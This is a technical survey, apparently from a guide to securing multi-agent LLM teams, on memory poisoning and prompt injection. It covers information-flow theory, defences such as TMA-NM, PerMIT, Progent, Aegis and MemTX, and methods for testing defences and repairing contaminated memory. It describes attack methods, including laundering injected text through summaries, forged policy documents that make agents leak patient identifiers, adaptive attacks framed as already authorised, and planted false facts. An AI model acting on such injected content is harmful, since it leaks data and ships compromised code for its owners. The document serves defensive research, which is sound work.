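The theory began with secrecy, where the matching operation is declassification, a decision to release secret information. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced the condition that an attacker who interferes with a system should learn no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this condition:

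*p* := *u* × *s*

Here *s* is secret, anyone can read *p*, and *u* starts at zero, but the attacker can change it. An attacker who only watches sees zero, but one who sets *u* to 1 reads the secret.

The danger in endorsement is that untrusted content influences the decision to trust it. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a small programming language that permits endorsement only at points in the program that untrusted data has not influenced. In a team of agents, the words "verified by the owner" in a note must not count as evidence for the note, and an agent that has just read a web page must not be able to promote the page's claims.

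Cecchetti and colleagues also introduced transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. They show why this is needed with a sealed-bid auction in which Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer, who endorses both bids and announces the winner. If the label on Bob's bid is so secret that Bob cannot read the bid, the usual flow rules let him submit "Alice's bid plus 1" without seeing Alice's bid, and he always wins by the smallest possible margin. If the auctioneer instead requires a label that lets Bob read his own bid, Alice's secret bid cannot flow into it.

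Under FIDES, an agent can pass on hidden text by its variable name without reading it. If that agent is supposed to check another's work, its recommendation to trust the text would be worthless, because it would not know what the text says.

Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement. Kanniwadi and Myers define it by comparing attackers. An attacker "mauls" data by changing it as a function of something that may be hidden from the attacker, as Bob did. A program *p* has nonmalleable information flow if, for every attacker *A*, some attacker *A*′ who cannot maul could achieve the same result:

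∀*A* ∃*A*′: ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*′⟧,

where ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ stands for the program's trusted outputs and everything the attacker learns from the run. The faulty auction fails because no bidder who has to name a figure outright could match Bob's results.

They also prove that if a program passes their label checks, an attacker can achieve only what is possible through its endorsements and declassifications. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those few points in the code. The proof covers only a small programming language, but an owner still benefits from having few endorsement points and knowing where they are.

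A team of agents cannot entirely prevent untrusted content from influencing endorsement, since a web page can always prompt the planner to ask for approval. The owner can separate the request from the decision by letting any agent ask but requiring the answer to come from a person, source or program that the page cannot influence. The page's author can still choose which questions to raise and how often, so the harness should limit the number of requests.

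An owner has four main ways to make the decision:

| Route | What raises the trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one exact action | The owner accepts it | The owner approves without checking |
| Agreement of independent sources | Several trusted sources confirm the same value | The sources share an origin |
| Conversion to a narrow format | A program accepts only certain values | A harmful value fits the format |
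| Votes by identified parties | Enough reviewers accept an entry | Honest reviewers make mistakes |

### How TMA-NM decides whether an agent may act

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) combines approval with agreement between sources in a system called TMA-NM. The harness records the origin of each memory item when the agent writes it. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support a consequential action, such as a payment or a settings change, while items from outside cannot. Summaries and the outputs of trusted tools inherit any distrust of their inputs, as with the labels described earlier.

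Before a consequential action, TMA-NM goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the value that matters for security, *v*, such as the payee or the new setting.
2. It collects the untrusted items in the retrieved memory that favour *v*. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm *v*. If there are at least two, it raises the level of the untrusted items and allows the action.
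4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
5. Otherwise it refuses.

The approval in step 4 is a single-use token that specifies the tool, the value and the amount, and includes a timestamp and a number that never repeats. The harness compares the token with the action at execution, so an agent cannot obtain approval for one payee and then pay another, or use the same approval twice. TMA-NM also records each decision in a tamper-evident log.

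Step 3 raises the trust of a whole item, although the sources have confirmed only one value in it. Suppose a note gives the correct server for one package and a false server for another. Confirming the correct server should not raise the trust of the false one. It would be safer to store the confirmed value as a new trusted entry and leave the note at its old level.

### What Louck proved and measured

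Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise the level of an item by transforming it. Let *D*(*x*) be the level that the defence gives item *x*, and let τ be a series of transformations that need no trusted party's consent. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and τ,

*D*(τ(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

The transformations are the agent's own summaries, repetition by a trusted tool, and several planted items that appear to confirm each other.

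Louck then described the memory system in TLA⁺, a language for specifications that software can check exhaustively. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The check produced three results:

- **Content and derivation records are not enough.** If the defence judges an item by its text, or by a derivation record that a paraphrase can break, an attack succeeds. The agent stores the untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
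- **The harness must record the origin at the time of writing.** Without that record, an untrusted item can authorise an action.
- **A recorded origin with controlled promotion is enough.** When only two independent sources or a fresh approval could raise an item's authority, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule.

The last result follows almost directly from the model's design, since the condition for acting is the security rule itself and the attacker cannot forge an origin. The check is still useful because it confirms that no other step in the model bypasses the condition. To extend the result to any number of items and sessions, Louck showed that no single step can break the rule. Software verified this for the small model, but the argument that size makes no difference was made by hand.

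Louck also ran a benchmark with eight models, in which agents in 12 fields of work made payments and purchases, changed settings and sent data. For each defence, the next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of legitimate actions it allowed without asking the user.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate actions with confirmation | Legitimate actions without confirmation |
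|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability-based control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attacks through each laundering channel, though the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2%. It sent legitimate actions that lacked confirmation to the user instead of blocking them permanently. When Louck removed promotion by agreement from TMA-NM in a separate test, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

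Tuning the content filter would not have stopped every laundered attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. Louck had a model score each item for malice and tried a range of thresholds. The strictest threshold stopped every laundered attack but also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold that let all the legitimate actions through, 26% of the laundered attacks succeeded.

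The row for capability-based control is meant to represent systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, but its figures are identical to those for no defence. Louck configured the control to assume that stored memory was clean, so it treated every retrieved note as trusted. Jiang and colleagues object that the failures concern only this configuration and do not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. This seems right, because a harness that stores a label with each note and returns both would not have the same fault. The row therefore mainly shows what happens when labels are lost between sessions.

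Louck tested a single agent's memory and left memory shared between agents out of scope. TMA-NM also gives no guarantee about answers that untrusted memory only biases, which leaves the same gap for a team as the FIDES tests did. The 0% result therefore doesn't apply to the example team, although the team can use the same steps if its labels stay attached to messages between agents.

### How much agreement is worth

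Suppose the owner has three trusted sources for a package's server address, and an attacker has compromised each with probability 2%. TMA-NM would accept an address that any two of them confirm. If the compromises are independent and every compromised source gives the attacker's address, the probability of a false agreement is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. That is roughly 17 times better than relying on one source.

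If all three sources copy their address from one upstream source with the same 2% risk, they are all wrong whenever it is. The probability of a false agreement is then 2%, so the owner has gained nothing from the extra sources. If a shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each source's 2% risk, the probability of a false agreement is about 0.3%, which is still higher than it would be if the sources were independent.

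Adding sources can also increase the risk. With five independent sources, two of which must still agree, the attacker has more pairs to choose from and the risk rises to about 0.38%. Requiring all three of the original sources to agree reduces it to 0.0008%, but then a single source that is offline or out of date prevents agreement.

Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources:

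| What the attacker controls | Successful attacks if TMA-NM only counts sources | Successful attacks if it also checks their independence |
|---|---|---|
| One source, two required | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent sources, two required | 67% | 67% |
| Two sources with a shared origin, two required | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent sources, three required | 0% | 0% |

Two sources count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common upstream data. This requirement derives from separation of duty. TMA-NM can compare the administrative domains it has on record, but it can't detect an undeclared dependency, such as when two documentation sites that look unrelated draw on the same package index.

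For the example team, sources have to be services that the owner chose in advance and that the harness contacts directly over an authenticated connection. The team's own files never count, because repetition adds no evidence. A second web page that the researcher finds doesn't count either, since an attacker could have written both pages.

### Approvals that the owner can check

PerMIT, the system that Jiang and colleagues propose, relies on confirmation by a person or a reviewing model. Its main agent never reads untrusted memory directly. A separate model with no tools searches that memory, and the main agent receives only an opaque name for the result, much as in FIDES. All tool output starts as untrusted, and so does anything the user pastes, because a stranger may have written it.

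When the agent tries to read or use a hidden value, the harness shows a reviewer the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The reviewer accepts or refuses the request. Accepting the request creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted, which avoids the difficulty with step 3 of TMA-NM.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. The one they call Action Integrity concerns tools that the owner has marked as sensitive. Every argument that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user has approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, typed input, timing and random choices but different untrusted content. Let DT be the complete record of what the harness displayed and what the reviewer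 decided, and let *B* be everything the agent did. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ *B*(ρ₁) = *B*(ρ₂).

Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only by changing what the reviewer sees or decides. Proof-checking software has verified both theorems for the single-user core of PerMIT, for runs of any length.

Neither theorem protects an owner who approves without reading. Action Integrity assumes that each approval reflects what the user wants, and Reasoning Integrity does not limit the effect of a displayed attack once someone accepts it.

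The experiments provide little evidence about careless reviewers. On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when a language model was the reviewer. But a reviewer that accepted everything let through only 0% to 10% of attacks, so most attacks failed even without careful review. The model reviewers also refused 3% to 14% of harmless requests when the main model reviewed its own requests, and 5% to 34% when two small Qwen models were the reviewers. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how people perform. In a test of ordinary tasks, PerMIT prompted for a decision about once per task, and a busy owner may well stop reading requests that frequent.

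PerMIT reduces the number of requests by letting the agent reuse an approval for the same value and tool, whereas Louck's tokens work only once. A reusable approval doesn't cover the purpose, the date or the other arguments in the call. If the owner approves an old package version for an internal test, PerMIT would let the release agent install the same version for customers a month later. Two values that the owner approved separately can also be combined in one action that nobody has reviewed as a whole. Reuse is reasonable for a customer's telephone number, but a change to what the team ships needs an approval that covers the entire action and then expires.

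### A narrow format limits the choices

A program can convert untrusted text into a value of a narrow type, such as one item from a list, instead of asking anyone to approve the text. Costa and colleagues suggested that a policy might accept such a value because it cannot contain an injected instruction. In PerMIT, a stricter design by Jiang and colleagues, the model without tools can fill in a fixed form from untrusted memory, but the completed form remains untrusted until someone confirms it.

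Without that confirmation, every permitted value has to be safe, and so does every combination of values. The approved list fails the first requirement because it includes a flawed package version. As for the second, a release with 10 packages and three approved versions of each has 59,049 possible combinations, and nobody will have tested them all.

Converting content to a narrow format is still worth doing before an approval. An approver can check a request to use version 4.1 of a named package in seconds, while a paragraph of advice takes longer to check and can persuade the approver. A narrow format therefore works best for preparing a decision that someone else makes.

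### Promotion by votes

When many people or agents share a memory, they can all rely on one careful decision. PerMIT records each approval as a vote for that exact content and tool, with one vote per identity. An entry that collects *N* votes becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can rely on it without approving it again. This is like a candidate store in which users decide which entries to promote.

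A single rejection stops the promotion and starts a review by a panel of the next *k* eligible users who need the entry. If *m* of them accept the entry, its promotion resumes, and if enough reject it, PerMIT removes it. The panel prevents an attacker from deleting good entries by rejecting everything.

Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability that a harmful entry gets promoted in one attempt. Let *q* be the probability that an honest reviewer recognises a harmful entry, *f* the number of identities the attacker controls, and *g* the number of those that can sit on a panel. If *q* is the same for voters and panel members, the limit is

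(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + Σ C(*k* − *g*, *h*) (1 − *q*)^*h* *q*^(*k* − *g* − *h*),

where the sum runs from *h* = *m* − *g* to *h* = *k* − *g* and *h* counts the honest panel members who wrongly accept.

Their main example has *N* = 10, *f* = 2, *k* = 31, *m* = 20, *g* = 1 and *q* = 0.6. Ordinary voting then contributes 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, and the panel about 0.83%, for a total limit of 0.896%. Harmful entries are thus more likely to get in through the panel, even though it exists to protect good entries. Requiring more votes would not reduce the panel's contribution, because *N* does not appear in that part of the formula. But if reviewers recognised 80% of harmful entries instead of 60%, the limit would fall to about 0.0003%.

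The limit applies to each attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts that each succeeded 0.896% of the time, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. A shared memory therefore also needs a limit on how often one party can submit entries.

Honest reviewers are the main weakness. With *q* = 0.6, each accepts 40% of the harmful entries they see, and the voting scheme works only because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If all eight honest voters were copies of one model and made identical mistakes, the probability that they all accepted a harmful entry would be 40% instead of 0.07%. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that correlated mistakes raised the risk of both promoting a bad entry and removing a good one. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

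Across five billion simulated attempts, no attack strategy tested exceeded the calculated limit, though the simulated reviewers just made mistakes at set rates. In a test with language models, communities of up to 90 agents built shared notes on telecom support tasks, and none of 12 planted attacks was promoted. New agents that used the notes completed more of the work with two of the three models tested. With 90 agents, however, unfiltered notes produced higher average scores than community-confirmed ones for all three models. The comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that the gain comes from sharing and that voting lowers scores, so only its security benefit can justify using it.

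Voting doesn't work for a team of four agents, which could never reach ten votes. Even the experiment's communities of 12 agents were too small for a panel to reach the 20 acceptances it needed. Voting suits a large organisation in which many separate teams use the same notes.

### Approving the package server

In the example team, only the owner should be able to approve a new package server, because whoever controls the server can choose the code that the team ships. Louck recommends two independent sources for routine, reversible actions, three or more for actions that could do great damage or can't be undone, and a fresh approval from the user for the most serious ones. Adding a new server belongs in that last group.

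The approval could work as follows:

1. The planner proposes the address. The proposal stays at level 1 because it derives from a web page.
2. The harness writes the request from its own records. It shows the exact address next to the current one, lists the packages affected, and traces the proposal back through team memory and the findings file to the web page. Anything an agent wrote in support appears separately, marked as unverified.
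3. The owner looks for confirmation outside the agents' notes, for example in a signed announcement from the package's maintainers.
4. If the owner approves, the harness issues a token that allows the certified command to add that address to the approved list, for those packages, once and within the next hour.
5. The command creates a new entry at level 3. The web page, the finding, the note and the plan all stay at level 1.

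If the owner does not answer, the request expires and the current server stays in place. In this case the claim is false, so the owner finds no announcement and refuses. Once a server is on the list, the planner can choose it without asking again, so approving a bad address approves it for every later release until someone removes it.

The advice to stay on an older version of a package is less serious, since the team can usually reverse a bad choice with another release. Here the harness could accept agreement between two independent sources, such as the maintainers' list of supported versions and a database of security flaws run by another organisation. The database lists the flaw in the older version, so the two sources disagree, and the harness passes the question to the owner along with the entry for the flaw.

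## Testing the controls and repairing contaminated memory

The example team now has a restriction on every store, a label on every passage and a procedure for approvals. One wrong setting can make any of these fail. For example, a shell command might still reach the instructions file, or a search tool might return notes without their labels. The owner can find such mistakes by sending harmless content along the routes an attacker would use.

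### Following a marker through the team

A marker is a harmless, traceable piece of text that stands in for an attack. A random string is enough to show which files a harness loads, but the note-keeper would probably leave it out of a summary. A false statement with a distinctive detail, such as "the team downloads its packages from packages-7f3a.example", is more likely to be kept. No real server can have an address that ends in ".example", so the download fails if an agent tries it.

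The test has seven steps:

1. Copy the team, with its stores, permissions and saved sessions, to a machine that has no real credentials and cannot reach customers.
2. Put a different marker at each point where external content enters, such as a web page, a customer's email, a commit message and a package's installation files. At each point, try a plain statement, a direct command and a text that imitates company policy, because filters react differently to each.
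3. Give the agents ordinary work that lasts long enough for the note-keeper to write summaries and for every agent to compact its conversation.
4. After each handoff, look for the markers in the stores and in the requests sent to the models. Compare the label on each copy with the level of its source, and record any action based on it.
5. End all sessions, start new ones with an unrelated task and check again.
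6. Restore a backup and check once more.
7. Repeat the test with the controls off, then with the controls on but no markers.

Step 4 checks labels as well as actions because an agent that ignores a wrongly labeled marker may later act on a more persuasive text. It also needs a person or a separate model to recognise reworded markers, since an exact-text search will miss them.

Fixed markers reveal configuration mistakes, but they are weak evidence that the controls would stop a determined attacker. The owner should also give a tester the team's rules and approved lists, and let the tester revise each attack after seeing the result. Narisetty and colleagues recommend four approaches: wording optimised to get past the check, forged origins, messages written to persuade a person to approve, and attempts to learn secrets from the check's behaviour. A tester who knew the example team's list of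 approved servers would stop proposing new servers and instead promote a flawed package version that the list already allows.

### What to count

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Trials in which the intended effect occurred | All attack trials |
| Laundering | Items with a higher label than their least trusted source | All items derived from a marker |
| Blocked legitimate work | Ordinary tasks that fail only when the controls are on | Ordinary tasks that succeed with the controls off |
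| Approvals requested | Requests shown to the owner | Ordinary tasks attempted |

The last two measures are necessary because a team that refuses all work would score perfectly on the first two. A low number of approval requests is good only if the owner reads them, so the tester should add a few bad requests to the real ones and count how many the owner approves.

### How to read a zero

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

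*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. That is high if an attacker can keep trying, because at least one of 50 independent attempts at 3% each would succeed 78% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials.

Real trials are seldom independent. If the 100 trials are ten rewordings of each of ten attacks, and all rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled, so a test in which 100 commands fail doesn't show whether a false statement containing no command would succeed.

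A zero can also mean that the attack would have failed without any defence, as happened in part of Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes the list and can extend it after reading tool results, so an attacker can try to get a harmful action added. Narisetty and colleagues targeted this model with an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the list. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every injected goal for that setting, and ran the study three times.

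| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

The completion rates come from runs under the standard attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

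The zeros for office work cannot be used to judge Progent because the attacks failed there even without it. In one task, the user asked for a summary of the appointments on May 15, and an event description told the agent to forward a security code and delete an email. The agent received the injected text but answered the question and ignored the rest. When the researchers directly asked the agent to carry out the six injected goals, it achieved three, so it was capable of some of the harmful actions but did not take them when the instructions were injected.

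The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Progent may be hard to bypass, but the attack's mild wording, meant to persuade the policy writer, may also have made the agent less likely to obey it. The researchers acknowledge this. They did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions, which an attacker who knew the policy would naturally try next. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

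### False statements that no filter catches

Injected commands are easier to test for than plain false statements like the one about the package server. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how much such false statements damage an agent's memory. The memory system was Aegis, a product of Karunanidhi's own company.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer must be found in a long chat history. For each question, a model wrote three short chat passages that asserted a false answer. If the user had 20 playlists, for instance, the passages gave the number as 15. These 360 passages made up 1.2% of the memory, and Karunanidhi labeled them untrusted because they were meant to simulate outside content. Aegis retrieved 15 passages for each question and gave them to a model that wrote the answer.

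Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis screens everything before storing it, but it refused none of the 360 false passages. A filter that sees only the text cannot check whether the user has 15 playlists or 20. Aegis is fairly good at catching injected instructions, which it was designed to do. With a language model as the last stage, it caught 83% of them in one collection and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious-looking words. The paper's abstract reports a lower false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that is for a version without the language model, which caught only 62% of the injected instructions.

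Aegis has a second defence that ranks trusted memories higher. Leaving out some minor terms, each passage gets the score

*w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where similarity measures how closely the passage matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for the genuine conversation and 0 for untrusted content. An untrusted passage therefore ranks above a genuine one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ. At the default weights, *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The false passages reused the question's wording and beat the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544.

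| Contents of the memory | Accuracy, trust ignored | Default weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false passages are the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Harmless untrusted content as well as false passages | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false passages, but the correct answer is untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

In the last row, the higher weight pushed every untrusted passage out of the results, including the ones that contained the answer, and the model usually said that it did not know. The 70% in the row above overstates how well the control works, because none of the harmless untrusted passages in that test contained an answer, and removing them also removed distractions. The four runs behind these two rows cost only $11.22 in model fees. Tests of a trust-based control should include useful information from untrusted sources as well as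 attacks.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight high enough to stop a skilled attacker would also hide genuine outside content. That is plausible, but the experiment tried only two settings, and a weight between them might have stopped this particular attack. The proposed alternative is to limit how many of the retrieved passages may be untrusted, which nobody has built yet. The limit would probably need to be very strict, because in the same experiment three false passages among 15 caused all the damage, and accuracy was still only 47.5% when the higher weight had cut them to an average of about one. For the example team, checking labels before an action matters more than the order in which the planner sees its notes.

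These results come from one memory system and an attacker who did not try to improve the passages. A more determined attacker would probably do more damage.

### When contaminated memory looks like a faulty model

If tests miss a route and an agent starts to misbehave, an owner who suspects the model may retrain or replace it and leave the bad note in place. *The Misattribution Gap*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), argues that this mistake is nearly inevitable, and reports that an attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 documented failures.

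The researchers built a team of three agents that writes business and health reports from a shared document store. They then added forged policy documents that told the agents to include customer or patient identifiers, which the real rules forbid. Two safety classifiers, one of them trained to recognise memory poisoning, flagged none of the forged documents. The researchers took 64 cases in which the forgery had caused harm and applied three methods for tracing an agent failure from its logs.

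| Method | Blamed the model | Blamed memory | Called the memory evidence ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Searches the log by halves | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes through the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The headline result therefore comes from one of the three methods. Ahad and colleagues argue that an organisation with an ambiguous result would retrain the model anyway, but they did not study what organisations do. The methods come from a tool designed to find which agent caused a failure and at what step, so deciding whether the memory or the model was at fault was a new task for it. The tests covered 64 variations on one type of attack, chosen because the forgeries passed the filters, so they cannot show how often investigators misdiagnose real incidents.

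The paper also offers a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model, but the proof is sound only if the auditor looks only at outputs and classifier verdicts. It assumes that nothing in the logs distinguishes the forged document from harmless filler. But the logs include the retrieved documents, and in 59 of 65 cases the agent's written reasoning cited the forgery as its authority. An auditor could also run the model with a clean memory, in which case only a misaligned model would still misbehave.

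Ahad and colleagues' remedy relies on a similar comparison. It removes one memory entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the harm stops. It identified the forged document in 21 of 24 usable attack cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The researchers adjusted the procedure over six rounds before it met their targets, so it may do less well on new cases. It can also take a lot of computation, since a store with 91 entries could need up to 276 runs if every check takes three.

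In the three missed cases, the model kept writing patient identifiers after the forgery was gone, apparently because clinical language in earlier reports led it to. Removing a document is not enough if its influence remains in what the agents wrote afterwards. An owner who suspects contamination should therefore start by rerunning the failed task with the same model and an empty memory. If the failure disappears, the memory is the likely cause, and the owner then needs to find the source and everything derived from it.

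### Finding everything that came from a bad source

Searching for the bad text finds only copies that still use its words. If the harness recorded each item's inputs when an agent wrote it, the owner can follow those records instead. The owner marks every item that lists the bad source as an input, then every item that lists a marked item, and repeats this until there are no new items to mark. The marked items are the source's descendants, however much the wording has changed.

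A trace of a bad finding's descendants usually includes too much, because the lowest-input rule counts everything in an agent's context as an input. If the note-keeper reads 20 findings in one session and then writes 20 notes, every note descends from every finding, and one bad finding casts doubt on all 20 notes. Quarantining the descendants and rebuilding them from the remaining sources is therefore better than deleting them. Keeping separate sources in separate contexts reduces the number of notes to repair and also slows label creep.

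Restoring a backup can repair contaminated memory only if the backup is older than the contamination. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory system that returns to its complete earlier state after a fault, which matters because a single update can alter several connected records.

### Revocation that survives a restored backup

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each item when an agent tries to use it, to keep revoked content from returning. Revoking a source means declaring it and everything derived from it invalid. The check happens at the time of use because copies may survive in caches, search indexes and backups where the harness cannot easily find them.

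Every piece of memory, which Hu and colleagues call a page, has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the page. When an agent writes something new, the harness copies into its label the current counters of all the pages it came from, directly or indirectly. Let *r*(*m*, *p*) be the counter for page *p* that item *m* recorded, and *c*(*p*) the current one. The item is valid only if

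*r*(*m*, *p*) = *c*(*p*) for every page *p* among its origins.

Suppose the planner's notes derive from a web page whose counter was 0 when the harness saved a backup on Monday. On Tuesday the owner revokes the page, which raises its counter to 1. On Wednesday a disk fails and the owner restores Monday's backup. The restored notes still record 0, but ClawMMU keeps the current counters outside the backups, so the page's counter is still 1 and the notes fail the check. If the backup had included the counters, restoring it would have reset the page's counter to 0, and the notes would have passed.

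A note that fails may still be usable, because the harness ignores its old label and treats it as newly arrived content. Before a tool call, ClawMMU also checks that no important value, such as a payee or a server address, comes from a revoked source.

Nobody has implemented the ClawMMU design, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how often it would interrupt ordinary work. Each label has to list every ancestor's counter, which could make labels long in a memory that agents constantly summarise. The counters also need protection, because an attacker who reset them could restore revoked content. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

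### Repair in MemTX and MemLineage

MemTX and MemLineage are working systems. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only after passing certain checks. An agent's note starts as a draft. Before committing it, MemTX checks the evidence, the dates, any conflict with existing notes and whether any of the note's sources is awaiting revocation. MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while a new draft awaits a decision.

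If the owner later revokes a committed note, MemTX follows the recorded derivations and treats each descendant according to its type:

- it revokes facts that an agent inferred from the note;
- it quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies so that an agent can rebuild them;
- for a tool action, it records either that the team must reverse the effect or that the effect has escaped and nobody can reverse it.

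MemTX does not carry out the reversal itself. If a refund has already reached a customer, it only adds a log entry.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five models on 90 cases that they wrote, 60 with a trap and 30 ordinary tasks. It handled between 76% and 96% of them correctly, and scored highest with every model except GPT-5.5, where a rival system to which they had added revocation did slightly better. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine systems that caused no harm with any model. Switching off the repair of descendants lowered the success rate on the main test by about 11 percentage points. The comparison favours MemTX somewhat, since its designers chose the failures to test and rebuilt most of the rival systems themselves.

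A harder set of 56 cases exposed a serious gap in MemTX, which relies partly on the agent to declare where a note came from. In one group of cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring the source, then acted on it. All nine systems failed all of these cases with every model. Revocation would miss an undeclared copy for the same reason. In another group, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, and MemTX often accepted it.

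*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) automatically treats the entries from the latest search as possible sources of the next note, rather than relying on the agent's declaration. Each entry has a cryptographic signature, and a log that nobody can rewrite undetected stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every entry. Deleting an entry adds a tombstone marker and leaves the hash in the log, so an investigator can still prove that the entry existed but cannot recover its text from the log.

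MemLineage gives each link from a source *p* to a note *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, for example by asking a second model how much the source influenced the note. Only links above a threshold τ count. With higher levels meaning more trusted, the note's level is

*i*(*c*) = min{*i*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}.

This reduces label creep, because an entry that the agent retrieved but barely used does not lower the note's level. But influence fades with each rewording. In one test, the first link had weight 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker, so the fifth had weight 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22 and fell below a threshold of 0.3. MemLineage treats a note with no link above the threshold as trusted, so a stranger's claim could lose its label on the fifth rewording. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length. An owner can also set MemLineage to treat notes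 with no link above the threshold as untrusted by default, which is safer but produces more false alarms.

Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks whether the values in the call derive from untrusted data. If it has a trusted value, such as the account number on a verified bill, it can use that in place of a suspect one. When six banking attacks were run on a deliberately vulnerable agent, all six succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. With only six trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate with MemLineage is about 39%. The paper leaves tests against an adaptive attacker to future work.

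| | MemTX | MemLineage | ClawMMU (design only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it learns a note's sources | Recorded links, which an agent may omit | Latest search results, weighted by influence | Everything the harness tracked as an input |
| Effect of revoking a source | Repairs recorded descendants immediately | Marks the entry deleted but does not revoke descendants | Rejects descendants when an agent next uses them |
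| Main weakness | Undeclared copies | Weak links count as no link | No implementation or tests |

A team could combine these approaches by having the harness record every input, as in ClawMMU, and repairing each descendant according to its type, as in MemTX. Influence weights are more useful for deciding which descendants to repair first than for deciding which to skip, because any descendant the owner overlooks stays in use.

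### Revoking the web page

Suppose the false claim about the package server arrives during the trial week of auditing, before the owner turns on blocking. The harness records each step but stops none, so the release agent changes the server and ships a release. The owner then discovers that the address is false and revokes the web page.

| What came from the page | Effect of revoking the page | What the owner still has to do |
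|---|---|---|
| The finding | Becomes invalid | Keep a copy as evidence |
| The note in team memory, and any summaries that drew on it | Become invalid | Rebuild them from other findings |
| The release plan | Becomes invalid | Have the planner write a new one |
| The new address in the release settings | Becomes invalid | Put back the last address the owner approved |
| Text in sessions that are still open | Its label becomes invalid, but the text stays in context | End the sessions and start new ones |
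| Copies in backups and search indexes | Fail the check when an agent uses them | Keep the revocation counters outside the backups |
| Packages from the false server | The record of the installation becomes invalid, but the files stay | Rebuild the release machine from a clean copy |

Revoking the packages is not enough, because the harness did not track what their installers wrote to disk, so the derivation records end at the installation. Any file the release agent's account could change is suspect, even if no record links it to the web page. If the account could also change the harness's records, the owner cannot rely on them to find the other descendants.

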